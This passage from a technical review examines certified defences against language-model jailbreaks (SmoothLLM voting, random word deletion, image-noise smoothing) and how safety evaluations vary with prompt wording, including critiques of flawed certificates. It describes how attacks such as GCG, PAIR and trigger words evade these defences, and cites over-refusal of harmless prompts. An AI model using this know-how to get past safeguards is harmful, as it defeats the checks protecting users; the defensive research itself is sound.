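where i is the number of altered characters. The last term means that about 1.3 percent of attempts succeed no matter how many characters change. PAIR's success rate declined more slowly and levelled off higher, as one would expect of an attack that works through the meaning of the prompt.

They therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if a copy with at least k altered suffix characters still produces a jailbreak with probability at most ε. The original certificate corresponds to ε = 0. Since nothing is known about copies with fewer than k changes, the new certificate counts all of them as jailbreaks, which gives a lower limit:

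α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k changes land in the suffix)

Their main example uses a 240-character prompt that includes a 100-character suffix. Each copy has 24 changes, with k = 6 and ε = 0.05. They set k to 6 because the fitted curve first falls below 5 percent at six changes. On average, ten of the 24 changes land in the suffix, and at least six do so 97.8 percent of the time. A single copy is therefore safe with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 0.93.

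Using ten copies raises this above 99.99 percent, because the defence fails only if at least six of them produce a jailbreak. Kumarappan and Mehrotra aim for 95 percent and recommend ten copies, but two would be enough. A tie counts as safe, so both copies would have to produce a jailbreak for the defence to fail, which happens about 0.5 percent of the time.

### Votes amplify the majority

By the same arithmetic, adding copies weakens the defense when most copies produce a harmful answer. If an attacker builds a prompt differently, so that it fails on only 40 percent of copies, a vote over ten copies blocks the attack 37 percent of the time, and a vote over a hundred blocks it about 3 percent of the time.

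| One copy is safe | Ten votes | A hundred votes |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 20% | 3% | Almost 0% |

Voting amplifies whichever side has the majority. Someone who sees a successful attack and responds by raising N from 10 to 100 may make the defence much worse. (The figures for 50 percent are above one half only because ties count as safe.)

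Lin, Niu and colleagues prove a general version of this for any defence that takes a vote over altered prompts. To keep the chance of failure below η, they require

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/η)/(2N))

For a 5 percent chance of failure, the bound requires 0.89 with ten copies and 0.62 with a hundred. The bound is described as tight, but an exact calculation shows that 0.70 is enough with ten copies. Adding copies lowers the requirement toward one half, but never below it.

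The theorem makes no assumption about suffixes, but it does not establish whether α is large enough for a given attack. Lin, Niu and colleagues address this by assuming that α rises by at least L for each unit increase in q. They call L a Lipschitz constant, although that term refers to a maximum rate of change and L is a minimum. For an attack that survives heavy alteration, α has no such minimum rate of increase, so their "guaranteed" defence also depends on an assumption about the attack.

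Moving the threshold would help against some attack prompts. If the defence refused whenever the model refused at least one of ten copies, the attack that fails on 40 percent of copies would get through 0.6 percent of the time. But an ordinary question with a 5 percent chance of refusal per copy would then be refused 40 percent of the time.

Prompts that character changes barely affect are easy to find. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, that read as ordinary fluent text, and tested them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Without a defence, four of the models refused every prompt, and the average success rate over all six was 13.3 percent. With SmoothLLM, using ten copies and swapping 10 percent of the characters, the average was 15.2 percent. The rate fell from 56 to 49 percent on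 Granite 4.1, a difference that could easily be chance, and rose from 24 to 38 percent on Phi-4.

Pratap and colleagues suggest that misspellings alter the wording Phi-4 was trained to refuse but leave the meaning of the request intact. The vote could also contribute by amplifying the attack's success, since a prompt that works on 80 percent of copies wins a vote over ten copies 97 percent of the time. The evidence for the rise is weak. Its p-value of about 0.03 is not corrected for the study's 30 combinations of model and defence, and chance alone could easily produce one or two such results. The evidence that SmoothLLM gave no consistent protection is stronger.

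Semantic smoothing did no better on these prompts, with an average success rate of 16.0 percent. Rewriting a prompt without changing its meaning doesn't remove an attack that consists of that meaning. For a given prompt, the rewritten copies tended to be either all safe or all harmful, so more votes would have changed little.

### What ε can promise

The value of ε describes how often known attacks survived random changes on particular models. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their curves may not apply to other attacks or to models with more than 7 billion parameters, and they recommend fitting a new curve for every combination of model, attack and type of change. The type of change alone makes a large difference. For GCG on Llama 2, the curve for patches levels off at 4.3 percent and doesn't fall below 5 percent until 28 characters are changed. The defence in their example changes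 only 24, so with patches it could not get a certificate at ε = 0.05 from that curve.

Even for known attacks, the estimate of ε can be misleading, because ε is defined for a single suffix but estimated from success rates pooled over many prompts. Like stability rates averaged over photographs, the pooled rate hides differences between cases, and these differences determine whether voting helps. A pooled rate of 5 percent could mean that every suffix works on 5 percent of its altered copies, in which case ten votes stop practically all attacks. It could also mean that one suffix in twenty works on every copy and the rest never work, in which case one attack in twenty gets through however many votes the defence takes. The all-or-nothing votes that Pratap and colleagues observed suggest that the second pattern is realistic, at least for fluent prompts and rewritten copies.

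The pool also seems to include attacks that failed even unaltered, since the fitted curve for swaps starts at a success rate of only about 30 percent. On that curve, copies in the 240-character example with six or more changed suffix characters succeed about 2.2 percent of the time on average. Dividing by the 30 percent, to count only attacks that worked unaltered, gives roughly 7 percent, slightly above the assumed 5. Ten votes would still be ample if every suffix behaved like the average one.

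An operator can avoid the pooling problem by testing each known suffix on many altered copies and reporting the worst result alongside the mean. This gives a sound estimate for suffixes that people copy unchanged from the internet, but no guarantee for new ones. An attacker can keep searching until a prompt still works after the changes, and prompts found this way are not a random sample from the old ones. Defences tested only on fixed attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt.

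SmoothLLM's output also hides how close the vote was. The user receives one fluent answer whether the vote was ten to nothing or six to four, and SmoothLLM never abstains, unlike the image classifier of Cohen and colleagues. An overseer should therefore keep the tally for every prompt and review those with three to seven safe copies out of ten. This range would have an 82 percent chance of catching the prompt that fails on 40 percent of copies, but only about a 3 percent chance of catching the prompt in Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example. It would miss a prompt that jailbreaks the model on every copy, so unanimous votes for "jailbreak" need a judge that can tell a harmful answer from an ordinary one, which a search for refusal phrases cannot do.

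## Certificates from deleting words of a prompt at random

SmoothLLM's certificate holds only for attacks that fail once enough characters change, and nobody can check that in advance for a new attack. Deleting most of the words in each copy of the prompt gives a certificate without this assumption. If an attacker changes only a few words, most copies contain none of the changed words, and the model's votes on those copies are the same as they would have been without the attack.

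### How many copies an attacker can reach

The method was first developed for images. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, used it to protect classifiers against attackers who can change a few pixels by any amount. It keeps k randomly chosen pixels in each copy of an image, blanks the rest, and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions for the copies.

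The same arithmetic applies to words. Suppose a prompt has N words, each copy keeps k of them, and the attacker has replaced r. There are C(N, k) equally likely ways to choose the words to keep, and C(N − r, k) of these avoid every replaced word. The share of copies that the attack leaves untouched is therefore

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

Now make the same random selections for the original prompt and the altered one. The untouched copies are identical in both cases, so the base model gives them the same answers. Nothing limits what happens in the other copies. At worst, they all voted for the winning class before the attack and all vote for the runner-up after it. The winner then loses 1 − ρ and the runner-up gains 1 − ρ, so the answer is safe if

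pA − pB > 2(1 − ρ)

With two classes, pB is 1 − pA and the condition becomes pA > 1.5 − ρ. (Multiplicative smoothing, which hides features of an image at random, rests on the same argument but uses the simpler limit rk/N for the share of copies reached.)

Since pA cannot exceed 1, ρ must be above one half. A single replaced word appears in a fraction k/N of the copies, so a majority vote over copies that keep at least half the words cannot certify anything, however good the model is. The table gives the vote share that the winning class needs when there are two classes and the prompt has 100 words.

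| Words kept | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes | 6 changes | 7 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 69.1% | 77.3% | 97.8% | Impossible |
| 20 | 70% | 86.2% | 99.2% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 30 | 80% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| 50 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

No better bound is possible without more information about the base model. For example, the base model might refuse every request unless it sees a secret trigger word. On a clean prompt, every vote is then a refusal. Writing the trigger in r positions changes exactly a fraction 1 − ρ of the votes to compliance.

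Random deletion needs far fewer copies than Gaussian noise. At 99.9 percent confidence, 307 unanimous votes are enough to certify the full six changes in the top row, and more votes would not certify a seventh.

### Photographs survive heavy deletion

Levine and Feizi's classifier for handwritten digits received only 45 of the 784 pixels in each copy of an image. It still classified 96.7 percent of test images correctly, and it certified more than half of them against any change to eight pixels. The strongest attack they tried had to change 31 pixels in the median image, compared with 9 for an ordinary network.

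On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi kept 1,000 of each image's 50,176 pixels, or about 2 percent. Accuracy was 61 percent, compared with 76 percent for an unprotected network. The median certified radius among correctly classified photographs was 33 pixels, and at that retention rate even a unanimous vote could certify no more than 34. For a typical photograph, the certificate's formula therefore limits the radius more than the network does.

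Photographs allow random deletion because neighbouring pixels contain much the same information. Text is much less redundant, and deleting one "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### Masked words and an averaged worst case

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, applied the method to text classifiers. They replaced the deleted words with the mask symbol that language models such as RoBERTa learn to fill in during training. On AG News, a set of short news items sorted by topic, they masked 90 percent of the words and classified 91.1 percent of items correctly. They report a median certified radius of five words. On SST2, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, the best median radius was two words, and the accuracy at that setting was about ten points below the best on SST2. With 90 percent of the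 words masked, they could not train a useful SST2 classifier, because the few words that carry the sentiment were usually missing.

These radii appear to be one too high. The published algorithm raises the number of changed words until the condition fails, then returns that number instead of the last one that passed. This would explain why the reported median radius on AG News is one word with 40 percent of the words masked, even though each copy then keeps 60 percent of the words and no vote can certify even one change. Correcting the radii would lower the headline figures from five words to four and from two to one. *MaskPure* (2024) likewise reports a radius of one with only 10 percent of the words masked, where a changed word remains in 90 percent of the copies.

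A second problem is that the attacker can choose which words to change. A copy can only take a vote away from the winner if it originally voted for the winner. Zeng and colleagues therefore multiply 1 − ρ by β, the share of the reached copies that originally voted for the winner. This is correct for any particular set of changed words. However, they estimate β by averaging over randomly chosen words, find that it is close to pA, and use pA in its place. An attacker would choose the words for which β is highest.

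Suppose "love" is the only word in a ten-word review that expresses a feeling, and each copy keeps three words at random. If the model labels every copy containing "love" positive, along with 65 percent of the others, "positive" gets 75.5 percent of the votes. With β set to pA, the formula guarantees at least 52.9 percent after any one-word change. But if an attacker replaces "love" with "hate" and the model labels every copy containing "hate" negative, "positive" falls to 45.5 percent and loses. The condition derived above requires 80 percent of the votes, so under it this prediction correctly gets no certificate.

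Zeng and colleagues motivate their method by arguing that an attack rarely works when only some of its words survive the masking. *RobustMask* (2025) gives the same reason for masking documents in search ranking, where attackers edit documents to change their position in the results. This may well be true of most known attacks, and it helps explain why masking works in tests. But the certificate can be based only on copies in which none of the changed words survive.

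### Llama 3 trained on fragments

Certified Semantic Smoothing, a jailbreak defence from February 2026, treats part of the prompt as fixed, assuming the attacker cannot alter it, and makes copies with tokens deleted at random from the rest. A vote over the copies determines whether the model refuses or complies. Ordinary language models handle incomplete prompts badly, so the developers first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to work with them. They trained on 80 percent of AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and ran their main tests on 100 requests from JailbreakBench.

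The table gives the reported attack success rates. TAP, like PAIR, uses a second language model to refine the wording of a jailbreak.

| Defence | GCG | TAP | AutoDAN | Accuracy on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 68.9% | 72.1% | 96.5% |
| SmoothLLM | 3.5% | 4.1% | 8.2% | 74.3% |
| Deletion, 70% of tokens kept | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 94.1% |
| Deletion, 50% kept | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 86.5% |

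These measurements do not depend on any theorem. Some of the improvement may come from the fine-tuning, and running the fine-tuned model once on each full prompt would show how much. The last column is also hard to interpret, because the developers describe it as accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, but elsewhere report an MMLU accuracy of 67.9 percent for the version that keeps 70 percent of the tokens.

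The certificate has a more serious problem. The printed theorem requires

pA − pB > 1 − 2ρ

but its proof arrives at 2(1 − ρ), the same bound as above, which is larger by exactly 1. A later proposition also uses the larger value, so the theorem's formula may be a slip.

The printed condition is too weak to guarantee anything. When an attack affects fewer than half of the copies, the right-hand side is negative, so even a vote of 51 to 49 would be certified. The model with the secret trigger word, which the developers use to argue that their bound is tight, is a counterexample. If each copy keeps 70 percent of the tokens, the printed condition requires a margin of 0.4 to certify one change. The model refuses on every copy of the clean prompt, so the refusal is certified. But a single trigger word in the prompt would appear in 70 percent of the copies and change the answer to compliance.

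The next table compares the reported median radii, in tokens, with the largest radius that each condition allows for a prompt of any length. The figures for the printed condition assume that all 100,000 copies used for certification vote the same way.

| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Limit from the proof | Limit from the printed condition | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 90 | 34.2% |
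| 20% | 24 | 3 | 42 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 26 | 56.1% |
| 40% | 18 | 1 | 18 | 62.4% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 13 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 7 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 4 | 68.3% |

Every reported radius exceeds the limit from the proof. At 50 and 70 percent retention, the radii also exceed the limit from the printed condition, so the error in the theorem does not fully explain the excess. The recommended setting, which keeps 70 percent of the tokens, has no valid certificate.

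Keeping a smaller share of the tokens makes a valid certificate possible but lowers accuracy. Protecting against one changed token lowers MMLU accuracy by about six points compared with keeping 90 percent of the tokens. Protecting against six changed tokens lowers it to 34.2 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

### Noise in the image, with the text held fixed

Vision-language models take an image along with the text, so an attacker can also alter the image. Seferis and colleagues defend against this by taking a vote over noisy copies of the image, which covers such attacks as long as the text stays fixed. They tested the defence on the open vision-language model LLaVA 1.6, using harmful requests accompanied by an image, with Gemma 2 as the judge.

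Running 100 noisy copies on four graphics cards took 2.8 seconds, compared with 38 seconds for 1,000 copies and 1.6 seconds for a normal response. With 100 copies, the average radius was about half that from 10,000, and certified accuracy fell by about 15 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that much smaller samples sacrifice little. A small sample is still useful for screening. For one of the requests, the model gave mostly harmful responses under noise, and a handful of copies was enough to predict that "harmless" would never be certified.

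*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reduces the prompt to its core meaning and substitutes synonyms quickly to save computation. The researchers report larger certified bounds and less computation than earlier certified methods. Any step that processes the whole prompt before the random changes needs its own proof, because the attacker's words can influence that step. The same problem arose when researchers chose the noise level separately for each image.

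### Attacks on text and image together

Delattre and colleagues certify a verdict against simultaneous changes to the text and the image. They used LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier, on 400 memes whose words and picture are each acceptable alone but hateful together. The attacker can alter the image slightly and append tokens to the text. The defence adds noise to the image and replaces a quarter of the appended tokens with random ones.

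A majority vote could not certify even one appended token here, because the attacker's token remains in 75 percent of the copies. Delattre and colleagues avoid this by blocking the input when more than 0.0046 percent of the copies look unsafe. A blocked input then stays blocked if even a tiny share of its "unsafe" votes survives an attack. If the defence masked a quarter of the tokens instead of replacing them, the condition would be approximately pA > 1 − ρ. The condition printed in Certified Semantic Smoothing reduces to the same inequality with two classes, so it is nearly right for a filter that blocks on very few votes but wrong for one that uses a majority vote.

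The low threshold also accounts for most of the certified image radius. With σ = 1, an input gets a radius of 3.91 when only half of its copies are judged unsafe. The average radius reported for image noise alone was 3.99. For the combined method it was 3.76 with one appended token allowed, and the average text radius was 3.07 tokens. These averages cover about 100 memes that at least one method could certify.

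Such a threshold can cause false alarms, because with 10,000 copies a single "unsafe" verdict exceeds it. Delattre and colleagues checked that image noise alone did not cause "unsafe" verdicts, but their main test contained only memes that the classifier had already judged unsafe, so it does not measure how many harmless memes the filter would block.

The text certificate depends heavily on where the attacker can write. If the attacker can replace tokens anywhere, the average text radius of the combined method falls from 3.07 to 0.33. The defence must then randomize the whole text, and replacing a quarter of it cut the smoothed classifier's accuracy from 100 to 32 percent even without image noise. Randomizing only the appended part left accuracy at 95 percent. The largest text radius, eight tokens, came from replacing every appended token with a random one. This makes the filter ignore the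 end of the prompt, so nothing written there can affect it, but it will also miss a harmful request placed there.

They also tried random deletion on about 100 of the memes. When each copy kept half of the text tokens and image patches, the average share of "unsafe" votes fell from 100 to 12 percent. Deletion often removed one of the two cues that together make such a meme hateful. Adding noise leaves more of the combination intact, but a full certificate took about 500 seconds per meme on a high-end graphics card. A faster version took 44 seconds and gave somewhat smaller radii.

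### Changed words and changed meanings

The bound ρ counts the positions where two prompts of equal length differ. If an attacker inserts one word at the start of a 100-word prompt, every later word shifts by one, so nearly every position changes. Delattre and colleagues handle words added at the end by padding all prompts to a fixed length, so that each new token replaces one blank.

*CERT-ED* (2024) handles insertions anywhere in a text by deleting words at random and closing the gaps. Suppose each word is kept with probability 0.1 and an attacker inserts six words. All six are deleted in 53 percent of the copies, and those copies are indistinguishable from copies of the original. An insertion therefore counts as one change wherever it occurs. On four of five datasets, this method classified unaltered texts more accurately than masking and certified more altered versions of each text. Results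 were mixed on AG News, whose items average 38 words. In texts this short, it helps to know where the missing words were, which only masking preserves.

A paraphrase is still far outside either bound. "How do I open a locked door without the key?" and "What's the best way past a lock if I've lost my key?" ask for the same thing but have almost no words in the same place. If each copy keeps one word of the first question, the largest possible radius is four changes, and reaching it would require the model to recognise the request from single words. An attack that rewrites the whole question, such as PAIR, can change more than four words.

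The bound can also cover changes that should alter the verdict. Replacing "comforts" with "humiliates" turns "Write a message that comforts my classmate" into a request for bullying. If a certificate for the verdict "harmless" on the first request has a radius of one word, it guarantees the same verdict on the second. Zeng and colleagues define an attack as a change that preserves the correct label, but their certificate covers every replacement, including those that change the label. For a safety filter, a large radius around a "harmless" verdict is therefore a warning sign. A certificate is most useful for "harmful" verdicts, because attackers want to overturn those.

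### A certified verdict and the text that follows

The vote chooses a label, so the certificate covers the text the user receives only when the label determines that text. This is the case when the label is "refuse" and the system always sends the same refusal message. If the label is "harmless", the system still has to write an answer, usually by running the base model on the full prompt. An attacker could change that answer without changing the label, for example by making the model recommend the wrong dose of a medicine.

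Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that their voted verdict is a different kind of output from the model's response. They also propose a version for open-ended answers, in which a second model groups responses that mean the same thing and the system returns one from the largest group. If the second model groups the responses reliably, the certificate would cover which group wins, but not the wording of the returned response.

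Hase and colleagues' defence adds noise to the numerical representation of the prompt and combines the results each time the model generates a token. In principle, votes at every token could certify a whole text. Suppose a system generated each token by deleting words from the prompt at random, voting on the next token and adding the winner to the answer. If every vote had a radius of at least three words, changing three words of the prompt could not alter the answer, because each step would start from the same partial answer.

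However, the closest vote would set the radius for the whole answer, and ordinary writing is full of near ties between words such as "big" and "large". Sampling errors would also accumulate. If each token has a 0.1 percent chance of a false certificate, the chance of at least one in a 500-token answer could be as high as 50 percent.

### Which words the dissenting copies contain

A large majority in the vote can hide the fact that a prompt is already compromised. Suppose a 100-word prompt contains one trigger word that makes the model comply with a harmful request whenever the word appears, and each copy keeps ten words. The trigger appears in 10 percent of the copies, so the vote is 90 to 10 for refusal, and that result is certified against four further changes. Yet the base model complies when it is run once on the full prompt.

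An overseer can find the trigger without running the model again, because the system records which words each copy kept. Sorting the votes by word would show that the model complied with every copy containing the trigger and refused all the others. Harmful combinations of words are harder to find this way. A pair of words appears together in only 0.9 percent of the copies, so an attack that needs both would produce about nine dissenting votes in 1,000. The overseer should therefore also run the base model on the full prompt and investigate whenever its answer differs from the vote.

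## Safety scores averaged over many wordings of a prompt

SmoothLLM and random deletion alter prompts to protect a model in use. Evaluators alter prompts to measure how a model behaves, averaging the results over several wordings of the same request. Each user still gets the base model, run once on the wording they typed. The average can therefore accurately estimate how often the base model refuses harmful requests, even if one particular wording gets through every time.

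### Why the wording changes the score

A language model computes its answer from the exact text it receives, so two wordings of a question are different inputs, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the answers will agree. Even layout can change the answer. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only details such as colons, spacing, capitals and the numbering of options, trying ten random formats on each of 53 classification tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for a version of Llama 2. Larger models were also sensitive to formatting.

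In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions themselves, using paraphrases that a language model wrote and people checked. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks. On 15 of the 25 tasks with such paraphrases, they found two valid wordings that produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the performance of one version of Flan-T5 by 28 percent on average and raised that of a larger version by 46 percent.

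Some of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates when scored by the probability it gave each option. When a second language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation fell from 28 points to half a point. They conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of rigid scoring.

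Their own human check supports a narrower conclusion, that the average score barely changes with the template even though the grades on some questions do. People graded the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. For 27 percent of the questions, at least one template changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48 percent. Gains on some questions offset losses on others in the average, much as attributions from different baselines can cancel.

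A new wording can also change the question. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether models abandon an answer when a user pushes back. The researchers wrote five versions of each kind of pushback that were meant to be equivalent. The measured abandonment rate was 0.9 percent for one version and 25 to 30 percent for three others, which had dropped an explicit request to reconsider. For instance, a model told that its friends disagreed would reply that it has no friends, and the grader counted this as abandoning the answer. Replies of this kind made up between 50 and 99 percent of the apparent abandonments, depending on the model.

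### The case for the mean

Any single wording of a prompt is an arbitrary choice. If a model's scores on different wordings have a standard deviation of 5 points, the score on one random wording will typically be about 5 points from the overall mean. The average over 20 random wordings will typically be about 1 point from it. When the wordings resemble what people type, that average is also the best single estimate of how the model does in ordinary use.

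Averaging also makes comparisons fairer, because models do well on different wordings. Sclar and colleagues found that when one of two Llama 2 models beat the other by at least 2 points in one format, the other model won by at least 2 points in another format 14 percent of the time. Averaging over a fixed set of formats makes it harder for developers to exploit this by choosing a format that favors their model. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the average for judging a model's general robustness, but recommend comparing each model's best score when building a product around a single instruction.

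Running every question in every wording takes a lot of computation. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduce it with a method called PromptEval, which runs a small sample of template–question pairs and estimates the rest. It assumes that the probability of a correct answer is

1/(1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

where θᵢ measures how well template i works and βⱼ how hard question j is. With about as much computation as two ordinary test runs, the method estimated the whole distribution of scores over 100 templates on MMLU. The median needed few runs, and the extremes needed more.

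PromptEval is less suited to safety testing. Its formula has no term for a template that usually works well but fails on a particular question, so its estimates smooth out such failures. Polo and colleagues also found that overall MMLU scores varied little between templates, while scores within a single subject typically varied by about 10 points.

The ranking in a comparison can stay the same even when the scores change. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 19 recent models refuse biology research prompts. It repeated part of the test on five of the models with four different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, and those of the other three by 26.7 to 86.7 points, but the ranking of providers stayed the same throughout. Because the system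 prompt can change refusal rates this much, a single rate is of little use in judging a model unless the prompt is published with it.

A steady refusal rate is not necessarily a good one. Weidener and colleagues suspect that the Claude models' refusals come from a fixed policy applied before prompts reach the model, rather than from case-by-case judgement. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than earlier versions at distinguishing benign prompts from those with dangerous uses.

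### Two models with the same average

Suppose an evaluator tests a harmful request in 20 wordings. Model A always refuses 19 of them and never refuses the other. Model B refuses each wording 95 percent of the time.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average refusal rate | 95% | 95% |
| Refusal rate in the worst wording | 0% | 95% |
| Standard deviation across wordings | 22 points | 0 |
| One attempt succeeds, with the most effective wording | 100% | 5% |
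| At least one of 20 attempts succeeds, trying each wording once | 100% | 64% |

The two models are equally safe when people choose among these wordings at random. Someone who knows the weak wording gets through model A every time and can post it online for others to use. An attacker on model B can only keep trying, and needs 14 attempts for an even chance of success. Limiting the number of attempts per user therefore helps with model B but does almost nothing for model A once the wording is known. However, only model A's developer has a specific weakness to fix.

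One run per wording is not enough to distinguish the two models, because model A will give exactly 19 refusals and model B will do the same 38 percent of the time. Ten runs per wording are enough, because model A will fail all ten runs on its weak wording, while model B has practically no chance of failing all ten on any wording. The number of wordings also matters, because an evaluator who tries only five of the 20 will miss the weak one 75 percent of the time and give model A a perfect score.

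### The worst wording of each request

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of gap for ordinary requests in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. They wrote ten paraphrases of each request, checked them by hand, and had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with GPT-4's own. A score of 50 percent means the model's answers are as good as GPT-4's. The largest Llama 2 model averaged 29.2 percent over all wordings, but scored 9.4 percent with the worst wording of each request and 54.9 percent with the best.

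Almost no wording was the worst for all seven models, and even the three Llama models shared a worst wording for only about 2 percent of requests. No standard list of bad wordings would therefore have predicted these results.

There are two ways to calculate a worst-case score, and their results can differ greatly. The first averages the scores for each wording style over all requests and reports the worst average, which shows how much a fixed choice of style could matter. The second takes the score for the worst wording of each request and then averages over requests, as Cao and colleagues did. The second score is never better than the first, and it is closer to what an attacker can achieve, because an attacker can choose a different wording for each request.

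In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) calculated both for 370 harmful requests. They put each request to five models from 2024 and 2025 in its original English, as a paraphrase, in Chinese, in mixed English and Chinese, and as an indirect or hypothetical question. The table gives the share of requests that received a usefully harmful answer. The second column is the plain average of their five rates.

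| Model | Original wording | Average of five wordings | Worst single style | At least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro looks safer when its score is averaged over many wordings than when only the original wording is used, and the average places it third of the five models. It is the least safe by the measure in the last column. Most of the new wordings lowered its overall rate of harmful answers, but they also led it to give harmful answers to requests it had originally handled safely. Those requests made up 13 percent of the total.

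Taking the worst of several results can exaggerate a problem, because random variation alone will make one of them look bad. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by running the original wording five times on two of the models. The text of the answers often changed, but none of the 370 requests went from safe to unsafe, so the differences in the table for those models come from the wording. Changes in meaning didn't explain much either. When they left out rewordings that had lost the original intent, the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 27.8 to 25.9 percent.

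However, three of the four rewordings relied on the same machine-translation tool, so more varied wordings might well have exposed more failures.

Rewording also makes models refuse harmless requests. Of 250 harmless prompts, between 6 and 18 percent got an answer in the original wording but a refusal in at least one other wording. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes a dataset for studying this problem, with five paraphrases of each harmless request. An evaluator should report both kinds of failure, since a model that refused everything would have a perfect worst-case score on harmful requests.

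Averaging over types of request can hide as much as averaging over wordings. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on slightly altered versions of prompts they had refused. More than 20 percent of the alterations ended the refusal for some kinds of harmful text, such as ransomware notes, but none did for working malware.

Even the standard deviation can miss a rare failure. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) examines Llama Guard 3, a model that scores the safety of other models' answers. The answer "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" had an average safety score of 0.981 over many prompts, with a reported standard deviation of 0.009. Yet for at least one prompt, its score differed by 0.96 from that of another polite refusal. In a set of 10,000 scores, one drop of that size would lower the mean by only 0.0001 and produce a standard deviation of about 0.01.

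### Failures too rare for the test set

If a model fails once in 10,000 uses, 100,000 uses will produce ten failures on average. The chance of seeing none is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005 percent. A test of the same model on 1,000 prompts would show no failures 90 percent of the time.

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate, as in the tests that added patches at random. After 1,000 independent draws without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.3 percent, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 5 percent. A rate of 0.3 percent would still mean about 300 failures in 100,000 uses.

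The limit applies only to the distribution that the prompts came from. A thousand polite English paraphrases give no limit for requests in Chinese, or for wordings found by searching for failures. The prompts must also be drawn independently. If the 1,000 prompts are 50 requests in 20 wordings each, and failures depend mainly on the request, the test is closer to 50 draws than to 1,000. Zero failures would then show only that the model fails on at most about 6 percent of such requests.

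In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that a test was too small to produce. A test usually records whether each answer was harmful, but they instead estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to that query. A query with an elicitation probability of one in a million can still be more dangerous than the other queries.

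They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. For many behaviours, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks −ln p for the most effective query by about the same factor. Suppose p is one in a million for the most effective of 100 queries and one in 10,000 for the most effective of 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds, and applying that factor again gives an estimate for 10,000 queries.

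| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the most effective query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test. They tried the method on queries asking Claude models for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the typical error was larger, a factor of about 50.

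A comparison with a simpler method shows how averaging can hide the highest probabilities. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the (transformed) probabilities of all the queries, so ordinary queries determine its forecast. It underestimated the highest probability 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the method that uses only the ten highest probabilities. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look ready for release.

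Jones and colleagues assume that users' queries will come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that nobody adapts their queries to the model. Their method is therefore useful for estimating how ordinary risk grows with traffic, but it cannot forecast what a determined attacker will find. They also tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while a popular model receives billions.

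### When the change under noise is the finding

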